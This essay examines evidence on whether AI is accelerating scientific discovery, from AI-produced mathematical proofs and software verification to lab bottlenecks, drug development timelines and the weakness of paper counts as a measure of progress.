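In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives slightly more than *n* pairs, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that the exponent of *n* in the maximum number of pairs would approach 1 as *n* grew. Mathematicians widely believed this for decades, but an internal OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026.

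OpenAI explains that the model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of *n*. The proof did not give a value for δ, but Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that it can be 0.014. The extra factor of n^0.014 is only about 1.2 for a million points and about 25 for 10¹⁰⁰ points, but it grows without limit as *n* increases.

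According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. There was good reason to be careful, because seven months earlier an OpenAI vice-president had announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems when it had only found solutions that were already published (Live in the Future, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a database of these problems and had exposed the mistake, signed the paper that accompanied the May proof.

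The disproof overturned an 80-year-old belief, but by itself it looks like a single leap. Tech Jack Solutions points out that the exact rate at which the number of pairs can grow is still unknown. Sawin quickly improved on the result, but one refinement is little evidence that the whole field is moving faster.

The evidence that the field has sped up is the number and variety of results that followed. On 1 August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in areas from geometry to the theory of networks. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the solutions fill 249 pages, that every problem had been open for at least a decade, and that each solution has a Lean proof. None of the ten is a Millennium Prize problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Mowshowitz quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying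 that the company had tried other major problems without success but had not spent much on each.

The following month an OpenAI model solved one of the Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict an infinite speed, which is impossible in nature. The proof has a Lean certificate, according to Scientific American. It is less clear how much the model did unaided. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Levent Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denies this.

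So many results in such different areas, all within about seven months, are hard to explain as luck. Mathematics is probably the field where AI has done most to speed up discovery. But part of the surge may be temporary. Mathematicians had accumulated many well-known, precisely stated problems, and AI could quickly solve those within its reach and then slow down. Better models would bring more of these problems within reach, so a slowdown isn't certain. A good test would be to compare how long problems first posed in 2027 stay open with how long problems of similar importance from earlier decades did.

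### Programs and physical theories

Software engineers can also use machine-checked proofs to show that a program will never fail in a particular way. They have rarely done so because it takes so much expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it had found.

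It would be misleading to count each of the 123 libraries as 20 person-years of work, or almost 2,500 in total, because the seL4 proof shows that the whole core does what its specification requires, whereas many security properties are much narrower. For example, Claude's proof for one library, written for RISC-V chips, shows that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Still, hardly anyone would have paid experts to verify more than a hundred free libraries. AI has made a rare kind of work affordable, which is a real gain in capability even if it doesn't translate into a number of years.

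*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite answer. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Some of its answers at first looked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem, so the full set might take such a person up to ten working weeks, while the model worked through it for less than $150.

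AI can also do calculations that people had considered out of reach. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), a former theoretical physicist describes challenging AI companies to solve a problem from his old field, which Claude did a month later. The task was to calculate how particles scatter in a simplified theory that physicists use as a testing ground, including corrections up to the ninth level, each far more laborious than the last. Von Hippel chose a problem whose difficulty seemed to come from the amount of computation, because nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it.

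In both cases a person had already chosen the question. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026), a physicist, describes letting Claude look for problems that suited it. He and Claude built a set of tools for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. Many of these connections were correct but of little scientific interest at first, and Schwartz had to work with specialists to find questions that mattered to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the ability to carry methods between fields to help make AI researchers better than people. Schwartz's experience partly supports them, but it also shows that many correct results can be less valuable than a single result that researchers need.

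### More ideas than laboratories can test

In laboratory sciences, there is so far more evidence that AI saves time than that it speeds up discovery. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is about 16 per cent more time. These are the scientists' own estimates, and software developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

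About 41 per cent of the scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up the earlier stages of research, the bottleneck moves to experiments and checking. Suppose a laboratory's scientists think of 12 hypotheses a year and can test ten. If AI helps them think of 24, their backlog grows by 14 a year instead of two, but they still test only ten. Hall (2026) draws the same contrast from the study in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that kinds of work that AI may not do well yet still constrain discovery.

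A longer backlog still has some value, because the laboratory in this example could now choose the best ten of 24 ideas instead of ten of 12. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that when reasoning is abundant, choosing what to test becomes the scarce step, and that this choice should weigh plausibility, cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. A dull simulation that rules out a whole line of later experiments may be a better use of money than an exciting experiment that is unlikely to succeed.

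How much this helps depends on how well AI can tell strong hypotheses from weak ones, and some evidence suggests it still needs to improve a lot. *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026) tests whether AI agents can propose the mechanism behind a set of observations. The best agent, based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 22.7 points below reference hypotheses on the easier tasks and 32.1 points below on the harder ones. OpenAI has since released stronger models. Giving agents written scientific guidance made some of them faster but did not reliably improve their hypotheses.

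Scientists also seem to use AI more for other tasks than for generating ideas. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's use. For a similar study, *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Radar Digital's news report on that study, *Anthropic* (2026), generating ideas and hypotheses took up only 4.2 per cent of sessions in Claude's ordinary version, although the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries.

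Anthropic also used an economic model to estimate how much more research each field could produce with the same budget.

| Field | Output if everyone used current AI fully | Output if AI did all the non-physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1.96 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Statistics | 2.02 times | 15 to 16 times |
| Chemistry | 1.41 times | 3 to 4 times |

The difference comes mainly from physical work, which takes up about 40 per cent of researchers' time in biology, chemistry and materials science. If that share of a project doesn't speed up, Amdahl's law implies that the whole project can become at most 2.5 times as fast. Anthropic's figure is somewhat higher, presumably because laboratories in the model can put the resources they save on thinking into more physical work, or because extra thought replaces some experiments.

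These gains are calculated, not observed. According to Radar Digital, the model doesn't fully account for the cost of equipment and materials or for the quality of hypotheses. Research output also isn't the same as progress, especially if ideas get harder to find. But the table does give a sense of scale. Even if AI did all the thinking in chemistry, output would rise by much less than the factor of ten needed to fit a century's work into a decade. To go further, laboratories would need robots, more staff or more informative experiments.

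### Drugs and robot laboratories

The lung drug rentosertib shows how these delays add up in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target protein and to design the molecule. Going from the start of the target search to a candidate drug took about 18 months, according to Ren and colleagues (2024) in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. Insilico announced the candidate in early 2021. More than four years later, in June 2025, Xu and colleagues reported the results of a 12-week trial in 71 patients in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 in those on a placebo.

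The result is promising, but a trial this small can't establish that the drug works, and larger trials take longer. The result was published nearly six years after the search began. If AI had designed the drug instantly, the result would have come about 18 months sooner, making the whole process only 1.35 times as fast. AI has improved greatly since 2021, but it can save at most those 18 months unless it also shortens the testing.

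AI might help researchers choose better proteins for drugs to target. Fewer drugs could then fail, so each successful one would require fewer trials. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points to systems that search medical records for suitable patients, which could speed up trial recruitment. Neither would let doctors see a drug's five-year effects in less than five years.

AI companies have begun to develop drugs themselves. R&D World reports that Anthropic will run its own programme for neglected diseases, partly to gain experience and credibility with the drug companies that buy its software. An Anthropic executive did not say what the company would do with promising candidates, which a drug company would take into clinical trials. At the same event, Dario Amodei appeared with one of the scientists who spent more than three decades turning research on the hormone GLP-1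 into the drug Ozempic. If AI repeated such a success in five years, it would be much stronger evidence for Amodei's compressed century than designing a drug candidate quickly.

Robots could in principle remove the physical work that limits chemistry in Anthropic's table. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) described a laboratory in Berkeley in which software chose recipes, robots carried them out and a program analysed the products. The team reported that the laboratory made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. But Leeman and colleagues reanalysed the measurements in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that none of the materials was new. The automatic analysis had not reliably identified what the robots made. Until checking improves as well, a faster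 laboratory may mostly produce doubtful results more quickly.

### Measuring the pace of discovery

The number of scientific papers is the easiest thing to count, but it is a poor measure of discovery. The preprint server arXiv, where many scientists post papers before formal review, received 40,363 in September 2026, roughly double the monthly figure of two years earlier. If paper counts were a good measure, science would already be moving about twice as fast as in 2024. But arXiv explained in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", and on 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) reports that the total rose again in October, to 42,152. If the limit had reduced submissions, the count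 would have fallen without any drop in discovery.

Paper counts were unreliable even before AI wrote much of the text. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* is about how to organise AI scientists, while *Position* (2026), a paper on human and AI research teams, focuses more on the people who must check their work. It notes that submissions to two of the main AI conferences rose 10.4-fold between 2014 and 2024, faster than the supply of reviewers. Ho and Whitfill used paper counts as a measure of research effort to estimate *r*. This will become harder to justify, because a paper that took an AI system an hour would count as much as one that took a team a year.

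Citations don't reliably show whether AI is speeding up discovery. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI raises the impact of the individual scientists who use it but narrows the range of what science as a whole studies. Every user could therefore look more successful while fewer people explored unfamiliar questions. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues also reported a shift towards safer questions.

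In the survey of 250 scientists behind *Science at the Frontier*, 97.6 per cent expected AI to bring forward an important discovery that would otherwise take ten years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that this is a forecast and does not show that research has become faster.

A better method for mathematics would be to fix a list of open problems in advance, have specialists estimate when people would solve each one without AI, and then record every solution and every failed attempt. The failures matter because companies tend to announce their successes. Solving ten problems out of 12 would suggest a far more capable AI system than solving ten out of 1,000, and OpenAI has not said how many it tried before August. The list would also need new problems every year, or progress would seem to slow as the easier ones ran out.

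In laboratory fields, researchers could record how long projects take from the first idea to a confirmed result. They would have to follow every project that began in a given year, including those that failed or had not finished, because the early figures would otherwise be badly biased toward short projects. Suppose half of all projects take two years, half take eight, and AI changes nothing. Among the projects that began in 2025, only the two-year ones would have finished by the end of 2027, so anyone who counted only finished projects would see the average fall from five years to two.

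The most convincing measures are of things people want from research, such as crop yields, the energy a battery can store or how long patients survive. Publishing more papers can't improve them, and many have decades of records from which to calculate a normal pace. But they change long after a discovery is made. If AI designed an excellent cancer drug in 2026 and testing took six years, the drug would not begin to affect national survival rates until after 2032. A decade of accelerated medical research could be more than half over before survival rates reflected it.
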